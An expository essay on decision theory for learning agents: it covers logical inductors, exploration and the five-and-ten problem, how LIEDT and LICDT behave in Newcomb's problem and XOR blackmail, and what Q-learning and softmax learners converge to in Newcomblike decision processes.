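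### A market in mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory causes another difficulty. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knows its own code would be certain of its action before it had worked anything out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

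A *logical inductor* works like a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the inductor's probability for the statement, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Each day, a slow process publishes more theorems, as a community of mathematicians might, and programs called traders buy and sell shares. The prices form a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. ("Reasonably fast" means that the trader's running time grows no faster than some power of the number of days.)

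For example, suppose there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π. If the price of a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for large n, a trader could keep selling these shares and make unlimited profits, because only about one in ten would pay out. The price must therefore approach 10 cents long before anyone calculates the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. Each day, it combines the strategies of a growing list of traders into one large trader and finds prices at which that trader would not trade. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

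In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) gives the five-and-ten problem to an agent that uses a logical inductor. Each day, the agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. It reads its expected payoff conditional on taking each note from the inductor's market, then takes the note with the higher figure. Garrabrant shows that the market may never learn that the $10 note is worth $10.

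An action that is never taken has no reliable value because of how conditional bets work. Suppose a trader pays a price c for the agent's winnings, on condition that the agent takes the $10. If the agent takes the $10, the trader receives it and gains $10 − c. If the agent takes the $5, the market cancels the bet and refunds c. Traders can build such bets out of ordinary shares.

Now suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day it bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. The other traders do not have enough money to change the prices much, so the agent takes the $5. The rich trader was right about the $5, and the market calls off its bet about the $10, so it loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. A trader that correctly bets that the agent will get $10 if it takes the $10 also gets its money back, so it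 never becomes rich enough to correct the price. These prices still meet the definition of a logical inductor, because no trader can profit from bets that the market always calls off.

Garrabrant claims only that some logical inductors behave this way. Commenters on the post point out that an inductor can solve this example if it gives proved statements probability 1 and its prices always respect basic logic, because it can then use the proof that the $10 note pays $10. But the example stands in for problems where the agent cannot prove what an action would lead to and has to learn from experience, and it has no experience of actions it never takes.

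### Errors grow as an action becomes rarer

An agent that takes an action only occasionally can calculate its conditional value, but small errors may badly distort the result. To find the expected payoff given action a, the agent takes the part of its overall expected payoff that comes from cases where it does a, and divides this by the probability of a:

E[U | a] = E[U · 1ₐ] / P(a)

Here U is the payoff, and 1ₐ equals 1 if the agent does a and 0 otherwise. If the numerator is wrong by an amount e, the conditional value is wrong by e/P(a). Suppose, for example, that the agent's estimate of the numerator for the $10 note is 6 cents too low:

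| Probability of taking the $10 | Correct numerator | Agent's estimate | Resulting value of the $10 note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $4.94 | $9.88 |
| 0.1 | $1.00 | $0.94 | $9.40 |
| 0.01 | $0.10 | $0.04 | $4.00 |
| 0.006 | $0.06 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

The 6-cent error hardly matters if the agent takes the $10 note half the time. If the agent takes it only 1 per cent of the time, the same error makes the $10 note appear to be worth less than the $5 note. The agent then has a reason to take the $10 note even less often, which makes the error more harmful.

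*Musings on Exploration* applies this point to agents with limited computing time, citing a theorem from Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016). Kosoy studies the best estimates a fast program can make of quantities it has no time to calculate exactly. For a conditional estimate, the allowance for average squared error grows as one over the probability of the condition, so the errors themselves can grow more slowly than in the table. If the condition becomes 100 times rarer, the average squared error may be 100 times larger, which corresponds to a typical error about 10 times larger.

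### Why designers add exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent take every action sometimes. Garrabrant considers an agent that chooses pseudorandomly in a small fraction ε of rounds. Whenever it takes the $10 in one of these rounds, the rich trader loses its bet that the note is worth nothing. These losses eventually leave the trader too poor to control the price. If there is no predictor, the agent ends up taking the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds.

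The agent must actually take the action for this to work. One reader of Garrabrant's post suggested adding traders that would keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum. Another replied that the rich trader would still lose nothing unless the agent sometimes took the $10. The chicken rule, by contrast, works even if the agent never ends up applying it.

The agent also must not know when it is about to explore. Otherwise, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent this is a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

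Designers of *decision markets* face a similar problem. In these markets, people forecast the result of each available option, and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one. If she always picks the option with the best forecast, the forecasters do not always have an incentive to be honest, according to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021). Nobody can check a forecast about an option she rejected. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes an established solution, in which she chooses at random and gives every option some chance of being picked. She must then sometimes take an option she expects to be worse.

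Exploration can do enormous harm. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal and flying an aircraft downward when it is near the ground. An agent that keeps exploring in a world with irreversible mistakes will eventually make one. The post argues that an agent should take an exploratory action only if it believes the action is not a trap and the information will be worth more than the immediate loss.

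This reason for exploring applies only if the agent can use what it learns in later decisions. In the discussion of *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one commenter called exploration a hack. Another asked why, in that case, nearly all algorithms rely on it for the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The answer was that the gambler's early choices provide information for later ones, whereas in a one-shot problem exploration only makes the conditional values well defined. The first commenter would prefer a theory that uses the uncertainty an agent naturally has before it finishes deliberating.

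The objection seems right about one-shot problems, but natural uncertainty does not replace exploration either. An agent may be unsure what it will do and still take the $5, and the market then cancels every bet about the $10. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that an agent facing a single choice could learn from simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could simulate one of size 10⁹⁹⁹ in the same situation and see what happens when it explores. This would give the larger agent some evidence about the $10 note, although all of it might come from agents that took the note at random.

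## What random exploration teaches an agent that is being predicted

Exploration shows an agent the results of actions it would otherwise never take. When a predictor is involved, those results may depend on whether the predictor expected the action, and random actions are usually unexpected. *Predictable Exploration* treats this as the main flaw in using exploration to value actions. In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs to know what happens when it takes an action reliably, but exploration measures what happens when it takes the action unpredictably.

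Demski and Garrabrant imagine a randomly exploring agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A theft committed as a random experiment might be very profitable, because the interviewer may not be able to foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off, but an agent that steals habitually does not get the job.

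Random exploration can teach an agent a habit of defecting in a prisoner's dilemma that leaves it worse off. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent starts out cooperating with an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. When the agent defects at random, the opponent has still predicted cooperation, so the agent gets a better result and learns to defect. The opponent then predicts defection more often and defects too, which leaves both worse off. The agent never learns that its own change of habit caused the loss, because in each round its random acts are still unrelated to the prediction.

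### How often the predictor must foresee exploration

A made-up example shows how much foresight the predictor needs to change what the agent learns. An agent plays Newcomb's problem many times, with $1,000 in the transparent box and $1,000,000 or nothing in the opaque one. It takes its *habitual action* except on rare occasions, when it explores by taking the other action. The predictor always knows the habitual action and predicts it unless it foresees exploration, which it does with probability d each time the agent explores. The agent compares the average payoffs of the two actions under its current habit, and changes its habit if the exploratory action does better.

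If the agent habitually one-boxes, it earns $1,000,000 each time. When it explores by two-boxing, the opaque box is empty with probability d and full otherwise, so exploratory two-boxing earns an average of

$1,000 + (1 − d) × $1,000,000

This is more than $1,000,000 if d is below 0.001.

If the agent habitually two-boxes, it earns $1,000 each time. When it explores by one-boxing, it finds a full box only if the predictor foresaw the exploration, so exploratory one-boxing earns an average of

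d × $1,000,000

This is more than $1,000 if d is above 0.001, so the agent then settles on one-boxing. If d is below 0.001, it settles on two-boxing. Its starting habit doesn't affect either result.

| d | Exploratory two-boxing, when the habit earns $1,000,000 | Exploratory one-boxing, when the habit earns $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| 0.0005 | $1,000,500 | $500 |
| 0.001 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
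| 0.01 | $991,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

When d is 0, the agent ends up earning about $1,000 a round, although it could have earned slightly more than $1,000,000 by keeping a habit of one-boxing. Every average in the table is correct, but the $1,001,000 is q(two, π) for a policy π that almost always one-boxes, and it is available only while two-boxing stays rare. The agent's records would show that its income collapsed after it changed its habit, but it doesn't use this information because it compares actions under only one habit at a time.

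The threshold matches Lewis's condition for EDT to favour one-boxing, because under either habit the chance of a full box differs between the two acts by d. The predictor's overall accuracy matters much less. If the agent explores in 1 per cent of rounds and d is 0, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, but the agent still learns to two-box because all the errors fall on the exploratory acts.

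Learning may also be slow when d is just above the threshold. If d is 0.002, an agent that habitually one-boxes finds an empty box in about one of every 500 exploratory rounds. If it explores in 1 per cent of rounds, this happens once every 50,000 rounds on average. Until then, two-boxing appears to be better by $1,000.

### Two agents built on logical inductors

Abram Demski has analysed two agents that take their probabilities from a logical inductor, the market in mathematical statements described earlier. LIEDT is meant to be an evidential decision theorist and LICDT a causal one. Both need to explore in a way the inductor cannot predict.

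They do this with a sentence that refers to its own probability. Each day, the agent considers the sentence "the inductor gives this sentence a probability below ε today", where ε is a small number, and explores if the sentence is true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a similar example, the claim that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this same claim a probability below 80 per cent. If you expect to give it much less than 80 per cent, you should think it true and raise your probability, and if you expect to give it more, you should think it false and lower your probability. The only stable answer is therefore close to 80 per cent.

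Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's probabilities for such sentences converge to the number in the sentence, here ε. If the price stayed reliably below ε, the sentences would be true and traders could profit by buying them, and if it stayed reliably above ε, traders could profit by selling them. The agent therefore explores on about a fraction ε of days, and in the long run neither the inductor nor any reasonably fast program can predict which days those will be much better than by giving each day a probability of ε.

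When the agent explores, it takes the action it thought least likely given that it was exploring. With two actions, this splits the exploration evenly, so the agent takes each action on at least a fraction ε/2 of days.

On all other days, the agent takes the action with the highest value. The two agents differ only in how they define value:

LIEDT value of a = E[U | a]

LICDT value of a = E[U | a, exploring]

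U is the agent's payoff, and both expectations come from the inductor. LICDT judges an action by what happens when it takes that action at random. *Musings on Exploration* compares exploration to a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign a treatment at random so that nothing about the patients affects who receives it. An exploratory act should similarly be independent of the agent's disposition, as an intervention in a causal graph is. What each agent does depends mostly on how much the predictor knows, although from this independence one would expect LICDT to two-box in Newcomb's problem and refuse to pay in XOR blackmail, and LIEDT to one-box and pay.

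### Newcomb's problem for the two agents

Suppose the opaque box is worth 10 when full and the transparent box is worth 1. The predictor uses the agent's own logical inductor, and fills the opaque box with probability P(one), the inductor's current probability that the agent will one-box. If the agent counts its payoff from a baseline of 1, the value of the transparent box, its expected payoff is

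U = 10P(one) − 1[one]

Here 1[one] is 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 if it two-boxes, so the last term is the cost of leaving the transparent box behind.

Demski proves that LIEDT comes to two-box whenever it is not exploring:

1. P(one) is one of the inductor's own current probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about these. The inductor therefore treats P(one) as a known number, which is the same whether it conditions on one-boxing or on two-boxing.
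2. Exploration keeps the probability of each action from falling to zero. The conditional expectations are therefore well defined, and their errors shrink towards zero as the inductor learns.
3. The expectations approach E[U | one] = 10P(one) − 1 and E[U | two] = 10P(one).
4. Two-boxing is ahead by 1 whatever P(one) is. Once the errors are too small to reverse this difference, the agent two-boxes on every day that it does not explore.

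This greatly lowers the agent's average payoff, which is 9P(one). If ε is 0.02, the agent one-boxes on about 1 per cent of days and averages 0.09, whereas an agent that habitually one-boxed and explored equally often would average 8.91.

This is the tickle defence in a learning agent. The agent's action would be evidence about the forecast for an onlooker who did not know P(one). The agent does know P(one), which screens off its action from the forecast. Philosophers who use the tickle defence have to assume that the agent knows its own inclinations well enough. A logical inductor learns its inclinations because traders would profit from any lasting error about them.

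LICDT also two-boxes, and the proof is the same except that "exploring" is added to each condition. By contrast, the agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* one-boxes if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. That agent faces boxes worth the same amounts, but it scores whole policies and knows the predictor's accuracy from the start.

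Now suppose that the predictor knows exactly what the agent will do, even when it explores. The box is then full whenever the agent one-boxes, so

U = 10 × 1[one] − 1[one] = 9 × 1[one]

The predictor also foresees exploratory acts, so LICDT learns as easily as LIEDT that one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing is worth 0, and both agents one-box.

These predictors correspond to d = 0 and d = 1 in the earlier example. If a predictor knows the action with probability d and otherwise relies on P(one), the expected payoff from one-boxing exceeds that from two-boxing by 10d − 1 for both agents. One-boxing is therefore better when d is above 0.1. This threshold is higher than before because the transparent box is worth a tenth as much as a full opaque box.

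### XOR blackmail for the two agents

In XOR blackmail, a letter demanding money arrives only if either there is a disaster or the agent would pay, but not both. In Demski's version, the agent faces this problem every day. A disaster costs 2 and happens on one day in a hundred, in a pattern the agent cannot predict. The blackmailer can predict both the disaster and what the agent will do, and demands a payment of 1.

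When a letter arrives, LICDT values its options using the cases in which it received a letter while exploring. It lost 1 in those where it paid, because there was no disaster, and 2 in those where it refused, because there was one. It therefore pays whenever it receives a letter, whereas CDT, as philosophers usually apply it, recommends refusing.

LICDT's mistake is expensive. Ignoring exploration, an agent that habitually pays loses an average of 1.01 a day, compared with 0.02 for one that habitually refuses, because the paying agent suffers as many disasters and gets far more letters.

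The random draw doesn't protect LICDT because the blackmailer knows the result before deciding whether to send the letter. Similarly, if researchers assigned a drug at random but kept only the records of treated patients who stayed well and untreated patients who fell ill, the drug would appear to work perfectly even if it did nothing.

LIEDT also pays. But if the blackmailer knows only how likely the agent is to pay, the agent's actual choice has no connection with the disaster once the letter has arrived. Paying then only loses 1, so both agents refuse.

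### Why the two agents nearly agree

LIEDT behaves like causal decision theory when the predictor knows no more than the agent, because the agent's self-knowledge removes the evidence its action would otherwise give. LICDT behaves like evidential decision theory when the predictor knows more, because it learns about causes by experimenting with random actions. If the predictor knows the result of the random draw and responds to it, the response varies with the agent's action and so looks to LICDT like an effect of that action.

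Demski proposes a rule for such agents, the *law of logical causality*. If learning of an event would change the probability an agent assigns to its own action, the agent must treat the event as an effect of that action. For an agent that knows its own policy, a perfect predictor's forecast counts as an effect, since learning the forecast would reveal the action. A forecast based only on the policy does not count, since the agent would learn nothing new from it.

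The rule's answer to the smoking lesion problem depends on how the lesion acts. If the lesion gives people an urge to smoke, and the agent has already taken that urge into account, learning about the lesion changes nothing, so the agent can keep treating the lesion as a cause. But if the lesion acts after the agent has decided, as a tremor might make someone press the wrong button, the agent must treat the lesion as an effect of smoking.

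Causal decision theorists will object that a lesion someone was born with cannot be an effect of smoking, so the agent has the wrong causal graph. Demski suggests that an agent which learns causes by experimenting with its own actions would form this graph. That seems right if its own actions are its only source of evidence. An agent that also knew how termites spread would have good reason to doubt that posting a cheque keeps them away, but LICDT's formula has no step that uses this knowledge to discount the correlation.

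### When causal and evidential reasoning must agree

LICDT and LIEDT can disagree when an environment treats exploratory acts differently from chosen ones, as the interviewer might treat a one-off theft. LICDT's value for an action depends only on the exploratory cases, while LIEDT's depends on both exploratory and chosen cases.

Demski therefore restricts the comparison to *fair* problems. In a fair problem, if two agents settle on the same action probabilities, each action has the same expected payoff for both, whether the agent chose the action or was exploring. A fair problem is also *continuous* if the expected payoffs change continuously with the action probabilities.

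A continuous fair problem always has at least one equilibrium, a set of action probabilities that is a best response to the payoffs those probabilities produce. The strongly ratifiable policies that Bell and colleagues define are equilibria in the same sense. If LIEDT or LICDT settles in a continuous fair problem, it settles at an equilibrium. But either agent might never settle, and if both do, they might settle at different equilibria.

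Demski proved full agreement only for an easy case, in which the payoff depends on the action alone and no two actions have the same payoff. Both agents then learn to take the best action whenever they are not exploring. In a wider class of problems, the payoff depends only on the agent's action and, continuously, on the inductor's probabilities for the agent's actions. For these problems, Demski conjectures that any policy LICDT can settle on with some logical inductor, LIEDT can also settle on with some logical inductor, and vice versa.

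Fairness in this sense does not guarantee that the agents do well. Newcomb's problem with an equally informed predictor is fair and continuous, but its only equilibrium is for the agent to two-box as often as exploration allows.

A clearer result is available if one leaves out logical inductors and gives CDT and EDT the same causal graph. Demski shows that they permit the same policies under three conditions:

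- The agent takes every action with at least some small probability.
- The agent knows its policy when it evaluates its actions, and the policy favours the actions that come out best.
- Nothing except the policy directly influences which action the agent takes.

The values that CDT and EDT give to an action can differ only if the action is evidence about its causes. Under these conditions, its only direct cause is the policy, which the agent already knows, so

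E[U | a, π] = E[U | do(a), π]

The agent does not need to know its policy perfectly. If it is unsure only between policies very close to its true one, its action can only slightly change its beliefs about which policy it has. The difference between the two values shrinks to zero as the agent's knowledge of its policy improves.

The third condition is the hardest to accept. It fails in Death in Damascus if Death knows the random draw and the causal graph does not show this knowledge as an effect of the man's action. CDT then still recommends choosing between the cities at random, while under EDT randomizing has no benefit. The condition also fails in Troll Bridge, where a troll reacts to the exploration itself. Demski acknowledges that the condition requires an implausible amount of trust in the agent's randomness, and that a critic could say it builds causal reasoning into EDT.

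*A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (Demski, writing as abramdemski, 2018) also argues from how agents learn that CDT and EDT should agree. An agent's expectations about its actions should not be wrong in a way that experience could systematically correct. Suppose an agent plays matching pennies against an opponent who sees its move first. The agent always gets 0, although the other side of the coin would have earned 1. A CDT agent that uses these counterfactuals picks whichever side it least expects to pick, and comes to value each side at ½. If it could decline to play and receive ¼ for certain, it would still play and get 0 every time. An EDT agent expects 0 from either side, so it takes the ¼. An agent that learned values by exploring would also take the ¼, because the opponent sees exploratory moves too, so they also earn 0.

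The argument applies only to actions that the agent keeps taking, which abramdemski calls its major caveat. In XOR blackmail without exploration, a CDT agent always refuses and an EDT agent always pays. Each can correctly forecast the result of its action but never tests its beliefs about the alternative. A CDT agent would pay if it were required to behave like the limit of agents that explore less and less. But abramdemski gives no independent reason for this requirement, and thinks that XOR blackmail calls for updateless reasoning, since the blackmailer considers how the agent would respond to a letter that may never be sent.

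### Exploring against one's own forecast

Transparent Newcomb has the same feature, because the predictor considers how the agent would respond to a full box, which the agent may never see. *CDT=EDT=UDT* describes a version in which the small box contains $100 and the large one may contain $1,000. A perfect predictor simulates the agent in front of two full boxes. The real agent finds the large box full if the simulated agent takes only that box, and empty otherwise.

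Suppose the agent explores using a probabilistic version of the chicken rule. If it is more than 99 per cent sure that it will take some action, it takes a different one. The agent loses the full box here by exploring this way, although the rule seems convenient because it guarantees that the agent can never be certain of its action.

The agent sees a full box only in rounds where it is going to one-box. If it kept seeing full boxes, its confidence that it one-boxes on seeing one would rise above 99 per cent, and the exploration rule would then make it two-box. The predictor would foresee this and leave the large box empty. The agent can therefore see a full box only a limited number of times. After that, the large box is empty in every round, because the exploration rule would still make the agent take both boxes if it saw a full one.

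In XOR blackmail, the same rule can save the agent money, though for an equally strange reason: the agent refuses to pay because it is so confident that it will pay. Suppose the rule applies above 90 per cent confidence and disasters happen on one day in a thousand. If the agent paid on a tenth of all days, at least 99 per cent of its letters would come on days when it paid. It would learn this, become too sure that it would pay, and refuse. The agent therefore can't pay that often, and on most days the blackmailer foresees a refusal and sends nothing.

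Pseudorandom exploration, as in LIEDT and LICDT, avoids this loop but does not give the agent reliable values in transparent Newcomb. If the agent explores by two-boxing when it sees a full box, it does so only in the simulation, because the predictor then shows the real agent an empty box. The real agent gets no information from the simulation, so it never experiences two-boxing in front of a full box, however often it explores.

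The value the agent assigns to two-boxing when it sees a full box can therefore be anything. If a trader with most of the market's money bets that two-boxing on seeing a full box would go very badly, the agent one-boxes and usually sees a full box. If the trader bets that it would go very well, the agent habitually two-boxes and sees a full box only when it is about to explore by one-boxing. In both cases, the agent becomes almost certain that it one-boxes whenever it sees a full box, even though in the second case it usually two-boxes.

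This kind of problem remains even when the predictor foresees the agent's exploration. In another example from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent learns a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then takes $5 or $10. A much more powerful predictor foresees the agent's exploration but does not know the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives a large reward if the predictor expects that it would take the $5 on seeing a 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on a 0 and the $10 on a 1, which costs $5 half the time and wins the large reward the other half.

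Exploration does not lead the agent to this policy. When the bit is 0, no reward is on offer, so taking the $5 just earns $5 less. When the bit is 1, the agent's action doesn't change what it would have done if the bit had been 0. The agent learns to take the $10 in both cases and never gets the reward. Poker players face a similar problem, because how they play weak hands affects what their opponents can infer when they have strong ones.

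*CDT=EDT=UDT* suggests that an agent could get the missing evidence from two other sources. It could simulate itself with observations it has not made, and learn that it would two-box on seeing a full box. It could also notice that the large box is always empty in rounds where it would do this. Both facts are available to a logical inductor, but LIEDT and LICDT do not use them when they evaluate actions. Demski had not found an algorithm that does. He later stopped endorsing the post's general direction, but stood by most of its specific observations.

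## Reinforcement learners in environments that respond to their policy

Logical inductors are far too slow to run, so LIEDT and LICDT are purely theoretical. Engineers use simpler methods such as *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have earned more. Bell and colleagues asked what standard algorithms of this kind learn when the environment responds to the learner's policy as well as to its actions.

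### Newcomblike decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule T for the next state, a rule R for the reward, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. T and R depend on the current state s and the action a, but not on how the agent came to choose a. In a *Newcomblike decision process* (NDP), both rules can also depend on the policy π:

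next state: T(s, a, π)

reward: R(s, a, s′, π)

Here s′ is the next state, and either rule may involve chance. Both rules must cover actions that π never takes, so the value of an untried action is well defined even if the learner has no way to discover it. An NDP with only one state, such as the small version of Newcomb's problem, is a *bandit* NDP.

Self-driving cars face a Newcomblike decision process (NDP) with many states, and Bell and colleagues cite reports that people bully cautious ones. Recommendation systems are similar, since a viewer may skip a cat video for fear of being shown only cat videos afterwards. Most real environments are probably only partly Newcomblike. For example, most of what surrounds a car responds to what the car does rather than to its policy.

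One could also model the other drivers as players in a game. Game theory normally assumes that they respond in the way best for them, whereas an NDP allows any response. An NDP therefore suits drivers who reason badly about rare crashes or have only a rough idea of the car's policy.

Two properties of Markov decision processes do not always hold in NDPs. First, a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but in Death in Damascus the only optimal policy chooses between the two cities with equal probability. Second, when a Markov decision process involves only one choice, the best policy earns as much as the best action, but this is false in the small Newcomb problem. Many algorithms rely on the general form of this equality, known as the Bellman optimality equation.

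### Q-values and exploration

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners. Such a learner keeps a number Q(a | s) for each action in each state, which is its current estimate of the reward that will follow. After each step, it moves the estimate towards what it has just observed. In the method called Q-learning, the update is

new Q(a | s) = (1 − α) · old Q(a | s) + α · (r + γ · max Q(a′ | s′))

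where r is the reward, α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. In a one-state problem with γ = 0, Q(a) is simply a running average of the rewards that followed a. The estimate has no slot for the policy, so rewards that a earned under different policies go into the same average.

The learner also needs a way to turn Q-values into choices. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random. A *softmax* learner takes each action with probability

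exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the actions b and τ is the "temperature". Suppose two actions have Q-values of 6 and 5. At a temperature of 1, the learner takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it almost always does. Designers usually lower ε or τ over time, so that the learner explores a lot at first and less later.

### What a learner can settle on

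The central theorem applies to a learner that becomes greedy in the long run and whose Q-values become accurate whenever its policy converges. If the policy of such a learner converges to π, then π must be strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting, which means that in those states π uses only the actions that are best given π.

The proof is by contradiction. Once the policy has nearly stopped changing, the environment's response to it has too, so Q(a) approaches q(a, π). If π used an action that was worse than another, the worse action would eventually have the lower Q-value. A greedy learner would then stop using that action, so its policy would not have settled on π. Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning and two related methods, SARSA and Expected SARSA, produce Q-values accurate enough for the theorem if the NDP is continuous, the learning rates are suitable and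 the learner never stops exploring entirely.

In the small Newcomb problem, such a learner cannot converge to one-boxing unless it stops exploring. If it does stop, a weaker version of the theorem applies, in which the learner's Q-values need to be accurate only for actions it takes infinitely often, and the limit is guaranteed only to be weakly ratifiable. A learner that never finds out what two-boxing pays can keep one-boxing and collect 10 each time.

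Bell and colleagues prove that every continuous NDP has a strongly ratifiable policy. They match each policy π with the set of all policies that use only the best actions given π. Because the environment responds continuously, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some policy belongs to its own set, which makes it strongly ratifiable.

Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the man's policy favours, and to Damascus if the policy is evenly split. If the man stays in Damascus with probability one half or more, Death goes there and fleeing is better. If he stays with any lower probability, Death goes to Aleppo and staying is better. So no policy is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues think continuity is often realistic, because a predictor's estimates change smoothly with the policy if they come from sampling.

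Recent work deals with sudden responses by letting the agent alternate between policies. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies environments of the same general kind as NDPs. "Performative" means that using a policy changes the environment. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment it brings about. In a one-state problem, this is the same as being strongly ratifiable. The paper extends the definition to mixtures, where the agent draws a policy at the start of each episode and the environment responds to the policy it drew. A mixture is stable if no single alternative policy would earn more on average against those same responses.

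In the example with Death, the man could alternate equally between staying with probability 0.5, which sends Death to Damascus, and staying with probability 0.499, which sends Death to Aleppo. He earns 4.995 on average. Any fixed alternative would earn 5 against the same movements by Death, so the mixture is stable to within 0.005. Mixtures do not help in Newcomb's problem. With the predictions held fixed, always two-boxing would earn more than any mixture that sometimes one-boxes, so the only stable mixture is to two-box every time.

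With several states, even mixtures may not be enough. Mandal gives an algorithm that always approaches *local* stability, which weights each state by how often the agent's own policies visit it. This gives little weight to states the agent rarely visits, even though an alternative policy might reach them often. In one of his examples, a chain of states leads to either a rewarding state or a worthless one. Exact local stability is achievable there, yet some alternative policy beats every mixture by at least a fixed margin. Mandal can guarantee approximate stability against all alternatives if the policy has only a limited effect on how the states change.

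### Learners that never settle

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to go to each city with probability 1/2. As ε shrinks, an ε-greedy learner always puts nearly all its probability on one city, so its policy cannot converge.

Softmax learners can mix evenly, but Bell and colleagues prove that they also fail on some problems. The *Repellor Problem* has three actions arranged in a circle. Each action's expected reward is the probability of the next action in the circle, plus a bonus that applies only while all three probabilities are above 1/4. Near the even mix, which is the only strongly ratifiable policy, the bonus is about 5.1 times the action's own probability.

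If the learner ever converged, it would have to converge to the even mix. But if it takes one action slightly more often than the others, that action's reward rises, so the learner takes it more often still and moves further from the even mix. Lowering the temperature strengthens this effect, because a tiny difference in Q-values then produces a large difference in probability. The theorem shows that, with probability 1, a learner does not converge if it explores forever, uses the same learning rate for every action, and reacts ever more strongly to differences in Q-values.

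A learner whose policy never settles may still take each action in a steady proportion of rounds. For one-state problems, Bell and colleagues prove three conditions on these long-run frequencies. The conditions apply to learners that eventually take the action with the highest Q-value almost always, such as ε-greedy ones. An action's *habitual payoff* is its payoff when the agent always takes it.

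- All the actions with positive long-run frequency have the same habitual payoff. An action of this kind earns most of its rewards while it is the habit, so its Q-value approaches its habitual payoff, and the learner would abandon any action that had a lower one.
- If more than one action has positive frequency, then for each of them, some alternative must do at least as well while it is the habit. Otherwise the learner could keep that habit forever.
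- Suppose an action has frequency zero, although the learner keeps exploring it in the normal course of its habits. Then either it does no better than the habitual payoff under at least one of those habits, or its own habitual payoff is lower than theirs.

In *Asymmetric Death in Damascus*, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so the habitual payoff is 5 for Aleppo and 0 for Damascus. Because these payoffs differ, the first condition rules out any steady mixture of the two. The third rules out a long-run frequency of 1 for Damascus, because Aleppo yields 10 when Damascus is the habit and 5 when Aleppo is. If an ε-greedy learner's frequencies converge, the learner must therefore go to Aleppo almost every time and get about 5, though the best policy yields 6.67.

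The conditions are less decisive in Newcomb's problem, where they allow the learner to one-box almost always or two-box almost always. It is surprising that the learner could one-box almost always, since its policy cannot converge to one-boxing. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this could happen for an ε-greedy learner that explores 10 per cent of the time and averages all the rewards it has received for each action. One-boxing yields 9 and two-boxing 14 while the learner usually one-boxes, but they yield 1 and 6 while it usually two-boxes.

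After a few exploratory rounds of two-boxing, the learner makes two-boxing its habit. Two-boxing then pays only 6, so its average soon drops below that of one-boxing, which still reflects earlier rounds when one-boxing paid more. The learner switches back to one-boxing, explores again, and repeats the cycle. In the long run, one-boxing is its habit about 83 per cent of the time, and it earns about 8.8 a round. But if bad luck early on keeps it two-boxing for long enough, the average for one-boxing falls towards 1, and the learner never switches back and earns 5.5 a round.

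The learner does well in the first case because its averages combine rewards earned under different habits. An agent that compared the two actions only under its current habit, like the one in the example of partly foreseen exploration, would settle on two-boxing. Bell and colleagues' theorem therefore implies only that a learner that keeps exploring must two-box if it settles, not that every value-based learner ends up two-boxing.

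### Cooling speed and loss-averse rock-paper-scissors

Bell and colleagues also ran experiments, which suggest that softmax learners do reach strongly ratifiable policies in many problems if they cool slowly. Their main test was Asymmetric Death in Damascus. If y is the probability of going to Aleppo, then

q(Aleppo, π) = 5y + 10(1 − y) = 10 − 5y

q(Damascus, π) = 10y

These are equal at y = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the optimal one. Bell and colleagues preferred this version to the original because a high-temperature softmax learner mixes evenly regardless of what it has learned, so an even mix would have been ambiguous evidence.

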